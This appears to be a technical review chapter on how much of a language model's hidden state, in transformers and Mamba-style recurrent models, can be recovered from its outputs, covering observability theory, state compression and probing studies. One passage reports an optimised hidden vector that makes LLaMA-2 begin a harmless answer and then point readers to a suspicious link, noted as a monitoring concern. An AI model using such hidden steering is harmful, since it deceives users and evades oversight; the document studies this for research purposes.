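In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) apply observability to the text output itself. They treat a transformer as a dynamical system whose state is its context window, the last c tokens. At each step, the model uses the window to score possible next tokens, selects one, appends it and drops the oldest token. They call the model observable if the outputs determine the initial window, and reconstructible (called constructibility earlier) if they determine the current one.

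The paper's main theorem is that the last t entries of the window are reconstructible after t generated tokens, and the whole window is reconstructible after c tokens. The proof is short because the generated tokens are the window's new entries. If the user can also see the original prompt, the model is observable.

Both properties can fail if the model feeds back vectors instead of tokens. Liu and colleagues prove this by constructing a model whose visible output is constant whatever its starting state. The theorem does not show that these properties fail in trained models.

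The guarantee also fails when the provider adds a hidden system prompt, an instruction that the user can't see. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, both old models by 2026, a single hidden entry followed by a visible sentence from a set of film reviews. The models then generated up to 100 tokens, always choosing the highest-scoring one. In the first version, the hidden entry was a fixed token, one of 100 candidates. In the second, it was a fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens. In the third, it was a memory that the model rewrote at every step from its highest scores. The user knew the memory's starting entry but not how many scores it kept, which could be any number from 1 to 20.

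| What the user doesn't know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden token | 35% | 20% |
| Hidden vector | 70% | 15% |
| Size of the memory update | 80% | 30% |

Each percentage is the largest share of candidates that produced exactly the same text. This is the worst case for the observer, so a hidden token outside that group may be easier to identify. The percentages also apply only when the observer sees the chosen tokens but not the scores, because two hidden tokens can give different scores at every step and still leave the same token with the highest score.

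The visible prompt strongly affects how much is lost. Liu and colleagues optimised one to make GPT-2's scores differ as much as possible between hidden tokens, and the largest group of tokens that produced identical text shrank to about 1 percent of 1,000 candidates. The optimised prompt was a vector that doesn't correspond to any word, so an ordinary user couldn't type it. Optimising the prompt also helped distinguish hidden vectors, but it didn't help much with the rewritten memory.

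Two texts can agree for a long stretch even when the states behind them aren't equivalent. Liu and colleagues optimised a hidden vector that made LLaMA-2 begin a harmless answer exactly as it would have without the vector, then direct the reader to a suspicious link. This matters for monitoring because finding such vectors took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards.

### What carries over to a recurrent state

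The main theorem doesn't apply to Mamba, because the effect of a missing token only fades in a recurrent state, whereas a transformer's window drops the token completely after c steps.

The hidden-prompt experiments are a better parallel, because an unknown starting state also influences every later score without appearing in the text. But the fixed hidden token stays in the context at full strength, while a recurrent state usually decays. Two missing texts could therefore lead a Mamba model to produce the same output either because their effects never changed the top-scoring token or because the difference had already faded. So Liu and colleagues' percentages can't be used as estimates for Mamba.

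Another experiment used a hidden memory that halves its old content at every step and adds new content from the latest scores, which is close to a recurrent layer with a decay of 0.5. But the models weren't trained to use such a memory, and the experiment again tested whether the text reveals the size of the update, not the content of the memory. A direct test for Mamba would load different saved states, supply the same visible tokens, and count how many states produce the same text.

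*Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) studies how the error in telling two systems apart depends on how different their dynamics are. Telling two systems apart is easier than recovering a state from an enormous set of possibilities. The paper notes that systems with different dynamics can't be told apart by observation if their output distributions are identical.

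*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) provides evidence that a recurrent model's state can strongly affect its text. In Mamba-2, editing the state together with the token's running representation raised the number of successfully controlled answers from 114 to 333 out of 335. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both never did. These edits test whether a deliberate change affects the text. Recovering the state from the text is harder, because it requires ruling out every other state that would have produced the same words.

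## How much of a trained model's state reaches its outputs?

The equations of Mamba and Mamba-2 allow a model to use all of its state or very little of it, so researchers have to measure what a trained model does. The best measurements come from the previously mentioned efforts to shrink the state. Researchers can delete a direction in the state without changing the model's behaviour if inputs never affect it or if outputs never depend on it, so finding such directions involves controllability as well as observability.

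### Hankel singular values

For a time-invariant layer, the observability Gramian W gives the output energy of each state direction. Its counterpart on the input side, the controllability Gramian, measures how far inputs can drive the state in each direction:

P = Σ_k Aᵏ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)ᵏ

Neither matrix is enough by itself to rank directions, because both change with the choice of coordinates. In the earlier one-number model (A = 0.5, B = 1, C = 2), P is 1.33 and W is 5.33. Doubling B and halving C leaves the outputs unchanged but swaps these two values, so their product stays at 7.1.

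With more modes, the eigenvalues of PW are likewise the same in all coordinates, and their square roots are the layer's Hankel singular values. The largest singular value is the maximum size of the later outputs that past inputs of size 1 can produce through the state, where a sequence's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the one-number model it is 2.67.

Balanced truncation uses these values to shrink a layer. It changes coordinates so that P and W become the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal, and deletes the directions with the smallest values. Chahine and colleagues give the classical guarantee that the output error is at most twice the sum of the deleted values, times the size of the input.

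The two slow modes from earlier have decay factors 0.99 and 0.98. If B and C are both (1, 1), the Hankel singular values are 73.6 and 1.9. Deleting the second direction causes an output error of at most 3.9 times the size of the input, while the full layer can amplify an input up to 150 times. The deleted direction is roughly the difference between the two modes, which was also hard to recover from noisy outputs. In the four-mode layer that illustrated Kalman's division, the singular values are 5.3, 0, 0 and 0, because only one mode is both written and read.

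Shrinking the state works well for time-invariant layers, even during training. Chahine and colleagues cut an image classifier's state from 384 dimensions to about 93 early in training, and the classifier reached 85.7 percent accuracy, compared with 86.5 percent for the uncut model and 81.8 percent for a model that had the smaller state from the start. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer, 2025) instead adds a term based on the Hankel singular values to the training objective, so that the finished layers are easier to compress.

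A selective layer has no fixed A, B and C, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Three studies from 2026 therefore measured trained Mamba models on real text.

### GHOST scores each column of the state

GHOST, the method of Menezes and Kyrillidis, ranks the 128 columns of the state in each Mamba-2 layer. At token t, column i adds its content times C_{t,i}, its entry in the read vector, to the readout. GHOST scores each column by the root-mean-square size of this contribution over sample text. Ranking columns by the readout error from deleting each one alone would give the same order.

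The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which scores 13.17 when intact.

| Columns ranked by | Half deleted | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST score | 14.23 | 16.16 | 25.07 |
| Squared state only | 14.56 | 16.71 | 2,158 |
| Squared read vector only | 16.16 | 19.83 | 33.12 |
| Random choice | 17.77 | 30.14 | 64.21 |
| Size of the weights | 29.34 | 39.96 | 69.49 |

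Removing half of a trained model's state raises perplexity by about one point, though the increase is 3.2 points for the 130-million-parameter model and 0.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter one.

The last row gives reason to doubt that we can tell from the weights alone which parts of the state matter. Menezes and Kyrillidis compared each column's GHOST score with the size of the weights that produce its entries in the write and read vectors, and found no positive correlation across the model's 6,144 columns. Some columns are nearly inactive despite large weights, and others are active despite small ones. Deleting the columns with the smallest weights did more damage than deleting columns at random.

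### An exact account of one layer

Scoring columns one at a time misses cancellation between them. Bhattacharya avoids this problem in Mamba-1, where the gated readout is an exact sum of the modes' contributions. If m_{t,i} is what mode i adds at token t, the method computes a Gram matrix over a stretch of text:

G_ij = Σ_t m_{t,i} m_{t,j}

Deleting a set of modes causes a squared error equal to the sum of G_ij over all pairs in the set, counting each mode's pair with itself. Suppose one mode contributes 3 and then 1, and another contributes −3 and then 1. Deleting either mode alone causes a squared error of 10, but deleting both causes an error of 4 because their first contributions cancel. The matrix G gives the exact error for any deletion without running the model again. In 4,464 test cases, its predictions typically differed from the error measured inside the running layer by about one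 part in a million.

G describes only the content that the state held during this text, whereas the observability Gramian W describes the outputs that any possible state would produce. A mode that was empty during the text therefore scores zero under G, even if the layer reads that mode strongly.

Bhattacharya used the method to test whether the same modes matter in every text. The test kept 8 of the 16 modes in each channel, chosen in one of two ways. The fixed choice kept the modes with the most energy on average in other texts, and the fresh choice kept the most energetic modes in each window of 1,024 tokens. In the most affected layer of each model, the fresh choice had 0.44 to 0.57 times the error of the fixed one. This held for Mamba-1 models of several sizes, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and Mamba-2, where the test kept half of the 128 columns. The effect varies across layers,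 and in the last layers of the small Mamba-1 models the two choices do about equally well.

To find the cause, Bhattacharya held one token-dependent quantity at a time at its average value. A ratio near 1 means the fixed choice does as well as the fresh one.

| Held at its average | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Write vector | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read vector | 0.84 | 0.90 |
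| Step size | 0.72 | 0.77 |

(The Mamba-1 column gives the median over the four most affected layers, and the Mamba-2 column the median over all layers.)

The shift therefore comes mainly from what the text writes into the state, and to a lesser extent from what the layer reads. The step size hardly matters, which makes sense because all modes of a channel share it. In Mamba-1, the slow modes, which accumulate content over long stretches, change most in importance.

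The fresh choice has an unfair advantage, though, because the modes are chosen using the same text on which they are tested. With half the modes deleted, the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 had a perplexity of 11.84 with the fresh choice, better than the intact model's 12.38, and 14.16 with the fixed choice. Bhattacharya then chose modes using the first half of each window and tested them on the second half. This recovered only about a quarter of the fresh choice's gain, and the pruned model no longer beat the intact one. Part of the gap comes from the unfair advantage, and part comes from real changes in which modes matter most within a few hundred tokens. In every layer, the overlap between the sets of top modes also changed more between kinds of text than within them, but the median difference was modest, at 15 to 32 percent.

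### Most of the state's energy lies in one direction

Shang and colleagues measured the states of five Mamba-2 models on Wikipedia text. They summarised each head's state by its effective rank, which is 1 if all the energy (the sum of squares) lies in one direction and 128 if it is spread evenly over 128 directions. A 90/10 percent split between two directions gives 1.22. The median effective rank ranged from 1.16 to 1.33 across the five models, and about nine in ten heads had an effective rank of 2 or below.

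The dominant direction is close to the layer's average write vector, with a median cosine between 0.88 and 0.95. Write vectors, like read vectors, pass through SiLU and tend to overlap, which can produce this alignment. Successive write vectors in these models have a cosine of about 0.5. If every pair had that cosine and a head summed 100 of them with equal weight, the shared part would be 71 times as long as a single vector. The differences would mostly cancel, reaching only 7 times the length of a single vector, so the shared part would hold 99 percent of the energy.

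This makes most of the state, by energy, far easier to recover than in the general case, which needs at least 128 tokens. If a head's state lay exactly along one known direction, only 64 numbers would be unknown, one per row. One token's readout of 64 numbers would then determine all 8,192 entries, provided the read vector wasn't orthogonal to that direction.

The dominant direction is the least informative part of the state. Shang and colleagues compare it to a running mean, which summarises the context but doesn't record which items belong together. The specific associations are in lower-energy directions, which the readout also depends on. The readout's energy is spread over roughly ten times as many directions as the state's.

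When a state holds faint content next to a dominant component, a small error in the read vector can cause a large error in the output. Suppose a row of the state is (10, 1) and the correct output is the 1. A read vector of (0, 1) returns it exactly, but (0.1, 1) returns 2, so a 10 percent error in the read vector causes a 100 percent error in the output. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, prove that the worst amplification of this kind equals the condition number of the state matrix, if its columns are linearly independent.

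### Keeping a subspace instead of columns

Because the useful directions don't line up with the columns, Shang and colleagues built a compression method, BASS, that can keep any combination of columns. It averages B_t B_tᵀ and C_t C_tᵀ over sample text, then applies balanced truncation with these averages in place of the Gramians. In Mamba-2 the change of coordinates is exact, since every direction in a head decays by the same factor and mixing columns doesn't change the recurrence. Only the deletion afterwards introduces an error. In Mamba-1 the same mixing would couple modes that decay at different rates.

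A second step, SPAR, sets how many directions each layer keeps. Most layers have effective ranks near 1, but a few early and middle layers contain heads with ranks up to 12.8. SPAR therefore reallocates directions from layers whose Hankel singular values fall off quickly to layers where they fall off slowly.

The table averages results over the five models, which range from 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The recall test checks whether a model can reproduce a five-digit number hidden in a 512-token text.

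| Method | Perplexity increase, half the state kept | Recall retained | Perplexity increase, a quarter kept | Recall retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 1.6 | 67% | 111 | 1% |
| BASS, same size in every layer | 0.8 | 69% | 3.0 | 5% |
| BASS with SPAR | 0.3 | 97% | 1.3 | 77% |

Two of the five models account for most of GHOST's average of 111. Shang and colleagues obtained GHOST's figures by running its released code. Bhattacharya also ran that code and found that it silently deletes nothing on machines with Mamba's fast kernels installed, so reproducing these comparisons takes some care. After working around the problem, Bhattacharya still found GHOST slightly worse than keeping the columns that contribute the most energy to the gated readout.

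### A small change in perplexity can hide a large loss

Halving Mamba-2's state with BASS, using the same size in every layer, raises perplexity by only 0.8 points but reduces the model's recall by almost a third. We therefore can't conclude from the 0.3 points that half of the state never reaches the output.

Shang and colleagues kept a quarter of the 130-million-parameter model's state and varied only how they divided it among the layers. When the three layers most important for recall kept 64 directions each, the model reproduced 8 percent of the hidden numbers. When those layers kept 112 each and the other layers kept correspondingly fewer, it reproduced 52 percent. Perplexity fell by only 2 percent, from 29.20 to 28.67.

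Perplexity averages over every token, and very few tokens in a Wikipedia article depend on a number given hundreds of tokens earlier. A state direction that stores such a number may have almost no effect on the output until predicting the next token requires it. The direction is therefore observable on prompts that require the number, but nearly unobservable on most others.

A good score on one recall test doesn't show how much of the state affects the outputs either. BASS with SPAR kept 97 percent of the hidden-number recall at half the state, but it lost 8.8 percentage points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that requires broad context. That was no better than BASS without SPAR. In the 130-million-parameter model, recall of the hidden number depends mainly on layers 4, 10 and 14, while LAMBADA depends mainly on layers 19 and 20. In GHOST's own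 results, deleting half the state of the 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 65.6 to 51.8 percent, but accuracy on questions about everyday physics only fell from 73.3 to 73.1 percent.

Nazari and Rusch found the same in Gated DeltaNet. They halved the state of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and retrained it briefly. Its perplexity improved slightly, from 16.8 to 16.3, but its score for finding items planted in 4,000-token texts fell from 81.3 to 61.9. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which combines Gated DeltaNet with attention layers, the score on this test stayed at 100 when they halved the recurrent state. The attention layers can probably look up the item directly, so we can learn little from this test about what a hybrid's recurrent state contains.

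If deleting a direction changes the model's answers, that direction must therefore reach the output. But a deletion test can't show that a direction never reaches the output, because it may affect the answers only on prompts the test didn't include.

### How close do these methods come to the real Gramian?

Neither GHOST nor BASS computes the true Gramian, because GHOST counts only the current reading and BASS leaves out the decay weights. BASS can still rank directions well on average, because all directions in a Mamba-2 head decay at the same rate. If later read vectors have the same statistics as current ones and don't depend on the decay, the weights multiply the whole average by one number and leave the ranking unchanged. This assumption is weakest for recall, where a later read vector has to match something written to the state earlier. Averaging over many texts largely loses that link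 between a particular write and a particular read.

A more serious limitation for our question is that all three studies score each direction in the state by combining how much the inputs affect it with how much it affects the outputs. A low score can mean that the direction carries little information, or that it carries information that barely reaches the outputs. Only the second case is a failure of observability, and the published scores don't separate the two.

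Much of the deleted state appears to have been empty. Shang and colleagues repeated their experiment with subspaces chosen from the write vectors alone or the read vectors alone. When they kept half the state of the 130-million-parameter model, perplexity rose by 7.2 percent using both kinds of vector, 7.4 percent using only write vectors and 10.0 percent using only read vectors. In the GHOST table, too, ranking columns by their content alone does almost as well as the full score until very little of the state is left. The read vectors matter more in some other cases, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where using them alone was slightly better than using both when half the state was kept.

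Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, use a measure that includes the decay. For a given text, they build a table of the weight that each past input has in each future output. In a Mamba channel, the weight of input s in output t is C_t A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s. The rank of this table is the number of state dimensions through which past inputs affect future outputs. For a fixed linear layer, that rank is the smallest state size that could produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but for a selective layer it is only a lower bound on that size, because the matrices depend on the text.

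In practice, the measure is a smoothed version of the rank, since tiny nonzero values would otherwise count as full dimensions. Across small linear-attention and transformer models trained on artificial recall tasks, it predicted accuracy better than the nominal size of the state did. In Falcon-Mamba, it drops at tokens that separate one text from the next, as we would expect if the layer discards old content there. The measure can't detect content that is written but never read, because such content adds nothing to the rank. Finding it would require comparing the table's rank with the number of directions that the tokens wrote.

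### Do the important directions move?

Bhattacharya finds that the important modes change with the text, while Shang and colleagues delete half the state using one fixed subspace and lose very little. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Bhattacharya's method can only keep or drop whole modes or columns.

Suppose a model's state has four columns, and the model writes to it along (1, 1, 0, 0) when processing prose and along (0, 0, 1, 1) when processing code. The two most important columns are the first and second for prose but the third and fourth for code, so no fixed pair is best for both. However, the two write directions span a fixed two-dimensional subspace, and projecting the state onto it loses nothing for either kind of text. The important columns can therefore change while the subspace stays the same.

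Real models seem to be partly like this. When Shang and colleagues tested the 130-million-parameter model, keeping 64 fixed columns raised perplexity by 12 percent, and keeping a fixed 64-dimensional subspace raised it by 7 percent.

The choice of coordinates doesn't explain everything, because the best subspace also depends on the text, even when all the text comes from Wikipedia. As a check on leakage, Shang and colleagues also chose the subspace from the test text itself. With half the state kept, this cut the rise in perplexity from 7.2 to 3.5 percent for the 130-million-parameter model, and from 5.1 to 1.0 percent for the 1.3-billion one. Like Bhattacharya's fresh choice, this choice has an unfair advantage.

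The fixed subspace isn't unique either. Subspaces chosen from different samples overlap by 76 to 91 percent, compared with 50 percent for random ones, and some individual directions differ by up to 90 degrees. The compressed models still perform about equally well. The weaker directions have nearly equal Hankel singular values, so small changes in the sample reorder them. A researcher who interprets one of these directions may find no counterpart to it when the analysis starts from other text.

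The direct test would be to repeat Bhattacharya's comparison in BASS's coordinates, using prose and code as well as Wikipedia articles. If a fixed choice did as well as a fresh one, most of the movement would be due to the coordinates. The leakage check suggests that some movement would remain in BASS's coordinates.

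## What have researchers read from recurrent states so far?

Researchers who have the weights and the whole text can copy the state from the running model instead of recovering it from the outputs. Companies that serve these models sometimes store copies too. To save time, a server may draft several tokens with little compute and have the full model check them. If the model rejects part of the draft, the server has to go back to an earlier state. *ReplaySSM* (2026) explains that the state update has no inverse that is quick to compute, so serving systems such as vLLM save a copy of the state for every drafted token. Each copy is a long list of numbers, and several teams have tried to work out what information such lists contain.

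### Rebuilding a text from its final state

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran texts through Mamba models of 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, saved the final state of every layer, and trained a decoder to reconstruct the original text from those states. The decoder begins as a copy of the same Mamba model, takes the saved states as its starting states, and generates one token at a time. Training changes only the decoder's weights, so the saved states are the ones the original model normally produces. They trained a separate decoder for each text length, from 4 to 256 tokens.

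They scored the results with ROUGE, which combines the share of the decoder's tokens that appear in the original with the share of the original's tokens that the decoder reproduces. A perfect copy scores 100. The 130-million-parameter model scored 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. The score at 4 tokens is weak evidence about the hidden state, because the decoder also received each layer's last four inputs, which the layer keeps for its convolution. At 256 tokens, nearly all the decoder's information about the text has to come from the hidden state.

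Some kinds of text were much harder to rebuild than others. These are the scores for the same small model at 256 tokens:

| Text | ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

On news articles, the small model's decoder left out 50.8 percent of the numbers, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's left out 22.7 percent. Both decoders omitted numbers at a higher rate than any other part of speech. Among names, they omitted those of organisations most often, at 35.8 and 12.3 percent respectively. When a decoder got a number wrong, it usually got most of the digits wrong.

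The state has more than enough room for the omitted numbers. A text of 256 tokens contains at most about 4,000 bits, while the small model's states take up 18.9 million. The numbers are missing either because the model doesn't store them in a form that survives or because this decoder can't use the form in which they are stored.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may be the decoder's errors. They argue that these errors can't be severe because the method reproduces earlier findings, such as the decline with length. Two other results suggest that decoder errors do matter. First, when a text consisted of one token repeated 8 times or more, the decoder usually reproduced the right token but kept repeating it until it reached the limit of 300. Each decoder had trained on texts of a single length, so it could have learned where to stop without reading any count from the state.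 Second, the 790-million-parameter model did better than the 1.4-billion one at 64 and 256 tokens, even though its states are smaller.

The decoder is also a language model, so it can use context to fill in predictable words, such as "the", that the state doesn't contain. It can't do this for a phone number, so the gap between numbers and ordinary words probably overstates the difference in what the state stores. Hossain and colleagues found more omissions in texts that Mamba predicts poorly. This could be because the state stores unusual content poorly, or because the decoder is less able to guess missing words in those texts. Running the decoder from an empty state would show how well it scores by guessing alone.

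If the decoder reproduces an unpredictable number, that number must have been in the state, but omitting the number doesn't prove it was absent. Similarly, Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that a transformer's final vector determines the prompt, but they leave open how to extract the prompt efficiently.

The evidence on recency is also ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues write that the decoder omits tokens at the beginning of a text up to six times as often as tokens at the end, which is what decay would produce. However, their figure caption says that later positions have more errors. A decoder that writes from left to right could produce the pattern in the caption, because one mistake can cause errors in everything after it. More omissions at the beginning would fit the theory better, but a decoder trained to write the text backwards would be a useful check.

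### Where does the phone number get lost?

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, used the state to find out why Mamba is bad at looking things up in its prompt. They studied two Mamba-2 models, NVIDIA's with 8 billion parameters and Mistral's with 7.3 billion. The prompt names a person, then lists a phonebook, then asks for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model doesn't have to remember the whole phonebook. The ten-digit numbers in a 150-entry phonebook contain about 5,000 bits in total, but the requested number contains only 33.

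The models still did poorly on long phonebooks. Yarden and colleagues then made a second version of each prompt with the word "target" just before the right entry. Without that word, the model has to recognize the entry as relevant from a name it saw hundreds or thousands of tokens earlier. Adding the word more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

A model that outputs a wrong phone number may have failed to store the number, or may have stored it and failed to read it. To distinguish these failures, Yarden and colleagues trained linear probes on the states. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions, so that each probe had only 20 possible answers, and saved states at points after the target entry. One layer's state has 1,048,576 numbers, so each probe had about 21 million weights. On new prompts, the probes identified the profession more accurately in the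 flagged version, and could do so from much earlier layers, so the flag had improved what the model stored.

The probes don't show that the model uses the same directions to read the profession. Yarden and colleagues say they treat probe accuracy as a correlation. Their probes also had no penalty on large weights, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that such unregularised probes favour directions that fail an intervention test. In one version of the test, researchers copy the value along a probe's birth-year direction from one person's activations to another's. If the language model uses that direction, its answer should move towards the first person's decade of birth.

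Yarden and colleagues' interventions therefore matter more. They changed the step size Δ_t, which they call a selection gate (separate from the output gate described earlier). Because a larger step also speeds up decay, it doesn't strengthen every digit equally. With ten digits in a row and A = −1, raising Δ_t from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the amount written for the last digit but leaves the first only 28 percent stronger, because the first decays more while the other nine arrive.

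Researchers ran flagged and unflagged versions of a prompt and copied the step sizes of the target number's ten digit tokens from the flagged run into the unflagged one. This raised accuracy to nearly the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying these step sizes by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 percent or close to zero. The models can evidently read and use the number if they write it to the hidden state strongly enough.

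More probes suggested that the step sizes are too small in the unflagged version because the target entry becomes distinguishable too late for some layers. In the flagged version, a probe could tell the target entry from the others within one or two layers, using a token's running representation. In the unflagged version, the probe's accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the step sizes reflected the difference several layers after that. Yet copying the flagged step sizes helped most in the early and middle layers, some of which write to the state before the unflagged step sizes have adjusted.

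Access to the state showed that recall failed in this task mainly because of how the model wrote information to its state. From the text alone, one might reasonably have guessed that the memory was full, which is the usual explanation for Mamba's poor recall. The task is artificial, though, and ordinary text rarely has one clearly relevant entry among hundreds of similar ones.

### Are Mamba's states all nearly the same?

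Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about the 130-million-parameter Mamba. They hoped to use its state as a summary of a sentence, but different sentences gave almost identical vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.9999, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The vectors for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place of the entries the researchers inspected.

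Wagh and Singh then trained a small network on these vectors to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences, so its Matthews correlation was 0, no better than random guessing. When they trained it on the average of the model's output vectors instead, it scored 0.253, where 1 is perfect. They conclude that the state collapses towards a constant direction and that the output stage brings out information that isn't linearly accessible in the raw state.

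However, Wagh and Singh averaged each channel's 16 modes into one number, so their vectors don't contain the full state. A channel whose modes are 3, −3 and fourteen zeros has the same average as a channel whose modes are all zero. In control-theory terms, the average is a readout with a fixed read vector whose entries are all 1/16. The model's own read vector changes from token to token, so the model can pick up content that the average cancels.

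Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 can also differ in informative ways. Suppose two sentences produce the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1). Their similarity is 0.9999 because they share a large first entry, but the other two entries distinguish them perfectly. Subtracting the average of the two vectors from each leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. A large shared component would be unsurprising, given the near-rank-one states measured in Mamba-2.

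Such a shared component can easily make a probe hard to train. Wagh and Singh normalised each vector by itself before the first layer of their network, which doesn't remove what all the vectors have in common. Yarden and colleagues standardised each number in the state across many states, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and their linear probes worked. They used a much larger model of a different type, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It would be easy to repeat Wagh and Singh's test with standardised vectors and all 16 modes.

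Several of Wagh and Singh's own results don't fit the idea of a constant state:

- The same averaged state vectors gave 79.0 percent accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, though in a single run. A constant input would give about 50 percent.
- Output vectors taken at the ends of 32-token blocks also had an average similarity of 0.9999, yet a probe trained on them scored 0.246 on the grammar test. In the same comparison, the state vectors were slightly less alike, at 0.9992.
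- The paper gives two very different similarities for averaged output vectors. One is 0.9966, measured on 1,500 sentence pairs, and the other is 0.453, measured on ten unrelated sentences. The choice of sentences could account for some of this gap, but probably not for most of it.

The claim that only the raw state has this problem depends on the 0.453 figure. If the true value is closer to 0.9966, the output vectors are nearly parallel too, and similarity can't explain why one probe worked and another didn't.

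Wagh and Singh suggest that the shared direction comes from the write vectors, because the same weight matrix produces them for every text. But they average over the modes, and all channels in a Mamba-1 layer share the write vector, so the averaging reduces it to roughly a single number per token. The pattern across channels then comes mainly from the channels' inputs and step sizes, which seem a more likely source of the shared direction.

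The best evidence against a real collapse comes from Hossain and colleagues, who worked with a Mamba model of the same size. Their decoder rebuilt 128-token texts from the full states of all layers with a ROUGE score of 85.0, which it couldn't have done if different texts left practically the same state.

### Reading words from the state

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid read words from the state without training a probe on labelled examples. They measured how a small change in each number in the state changes the final layer's vectors, at the current token and later ones, and averaged these effects over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts. The averages form a matrix, called a Jacobian lens, that converts a state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Unlike a trained probe, which can pick up any pattern in the state, the lens picks up only directions that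 affect those final-layer vectors on average.

They tested the lens on prompts with a known intermediate step. For example, to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", a model can first identify the city as Seattle. Applied to the state in layer 28 of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. The same kind of lens, applied to the tokens' running representations, no longer detected the word in any layer while the model processed "its northern border". The prompt never mentions Seattle, so the model must have supplied the word and kept it in its state.

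The table shows how well the lens recovered such intermediate words from Mamba-2. A word scores 1 if it ranks first in at least one layer, about 0.5 if its best rank is tenth, and 0 if it isn't in the top 100 in any layer.

| Task | Running representation | State | State with its coordinates shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an intermediate step | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 |
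| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 |

The state did better than the running representation on all six kinds of task in Mamba-2 and on five of the six in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1. The lens also missed things. For example, the model correctly answered 5 to a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, but the lens did not rank "May" in the top 100 for any layer's state.

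Finding a word in the state doesn't prove that the model's answer depends on it. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the directions the lens found at each position, throughout the middle half of Mamba-2's layers. The model still gave the right answer to all 37 questions it had answered correctly before. The running representation may have carried the same content, or the state may also have stored it in other directions.

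### What does one coordinate mean?

Shuffling the coordinates almost completely destroyed the lens's readings, because a lens fitted in one set of coordinates doesn't work in another. The coordinates are partly arbitrary because, as we saw, for a fixed layer an invertible matrix V can change the state without changing any output.

The same is true when the matrices vary with the token. If we replace h_t with V⁻¹h_t, we also have to replace A_t with V⁻¹A_tV, B_t with V⁻¹B_t and C_t with C_tV. The weight of input s in output t becomes

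C_t V · V⁻¹A_t V ⋯ V⁻¹A_{s+1} V · V⁻¹B_s = C_t A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s

because every V meets a V⁻¹ and cancels.

Suppose the first number in a layer's state records whether the subject is plural, and the second records the tense of the verb. If the state is (2, 1), a read vector of (1, 0) returns the 2. An equivalent layer could store the sum and the difference, (3, 1), and read with (0.5, 0.5), which also returns 2. Each number in the second layer's state depends on both the subject and the tense, although the two layers behave identically.

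Cosine similarity also depends on the coordinates, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out for neural networks in general. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) from the earlier example have a similarity of 0.9999. If a program stores the first number of each vector divided by 100 and multiplies it by 100 when reading it, the outputs don't change, but the similarity falls to 0.5. This is another reason not to infer much from Wagh and Singh's figure.

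How much freedom there is depends on the form of the transition, which differs between the three Mamba designs. We can work out which changes of coordinates preserve each form:

| Layer | Changes that keep the transition in the same form |
|---|---|
| Mamba-1, all decay rates different | Reordering and rescaling the modes |
| Mamba-2 | Any invertible mixing of a head's columns |
| Mamba-3, all rotation angles different | Reordering and rescaling the pairs, and turning or reflecting each pair in its own plane |

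In Mamba-1, a change of basis V keeps A_t diagonal with distinct entries only if every column of V is an eigenvector of A_t, and so a multiple of one of the original axes. This fixes the axes, which we can label by decay rate, but not their scales. When two decay rates are close, their axes are only weakly fixed, because mixing the two modes barely affects the output.

In Mamba-2, every direction in a head decays equally, so the transition doesn't favour any axes, but the rest of the layer might. Mamba-2 applies SiLU to each entry of the write and read vectors separately, and a mixture of SiLU outputs generally isn't the SiLU of another mixture. An equivalent layer with mixed columns would therefore no longer be a standard Mamba-2 layer, and training could favour some directions over others. Even so, individual columns may not be meaningful. A fixed subspace preserves more than the same number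 of fixed columns, which suggests that much of the content is spread across columns.

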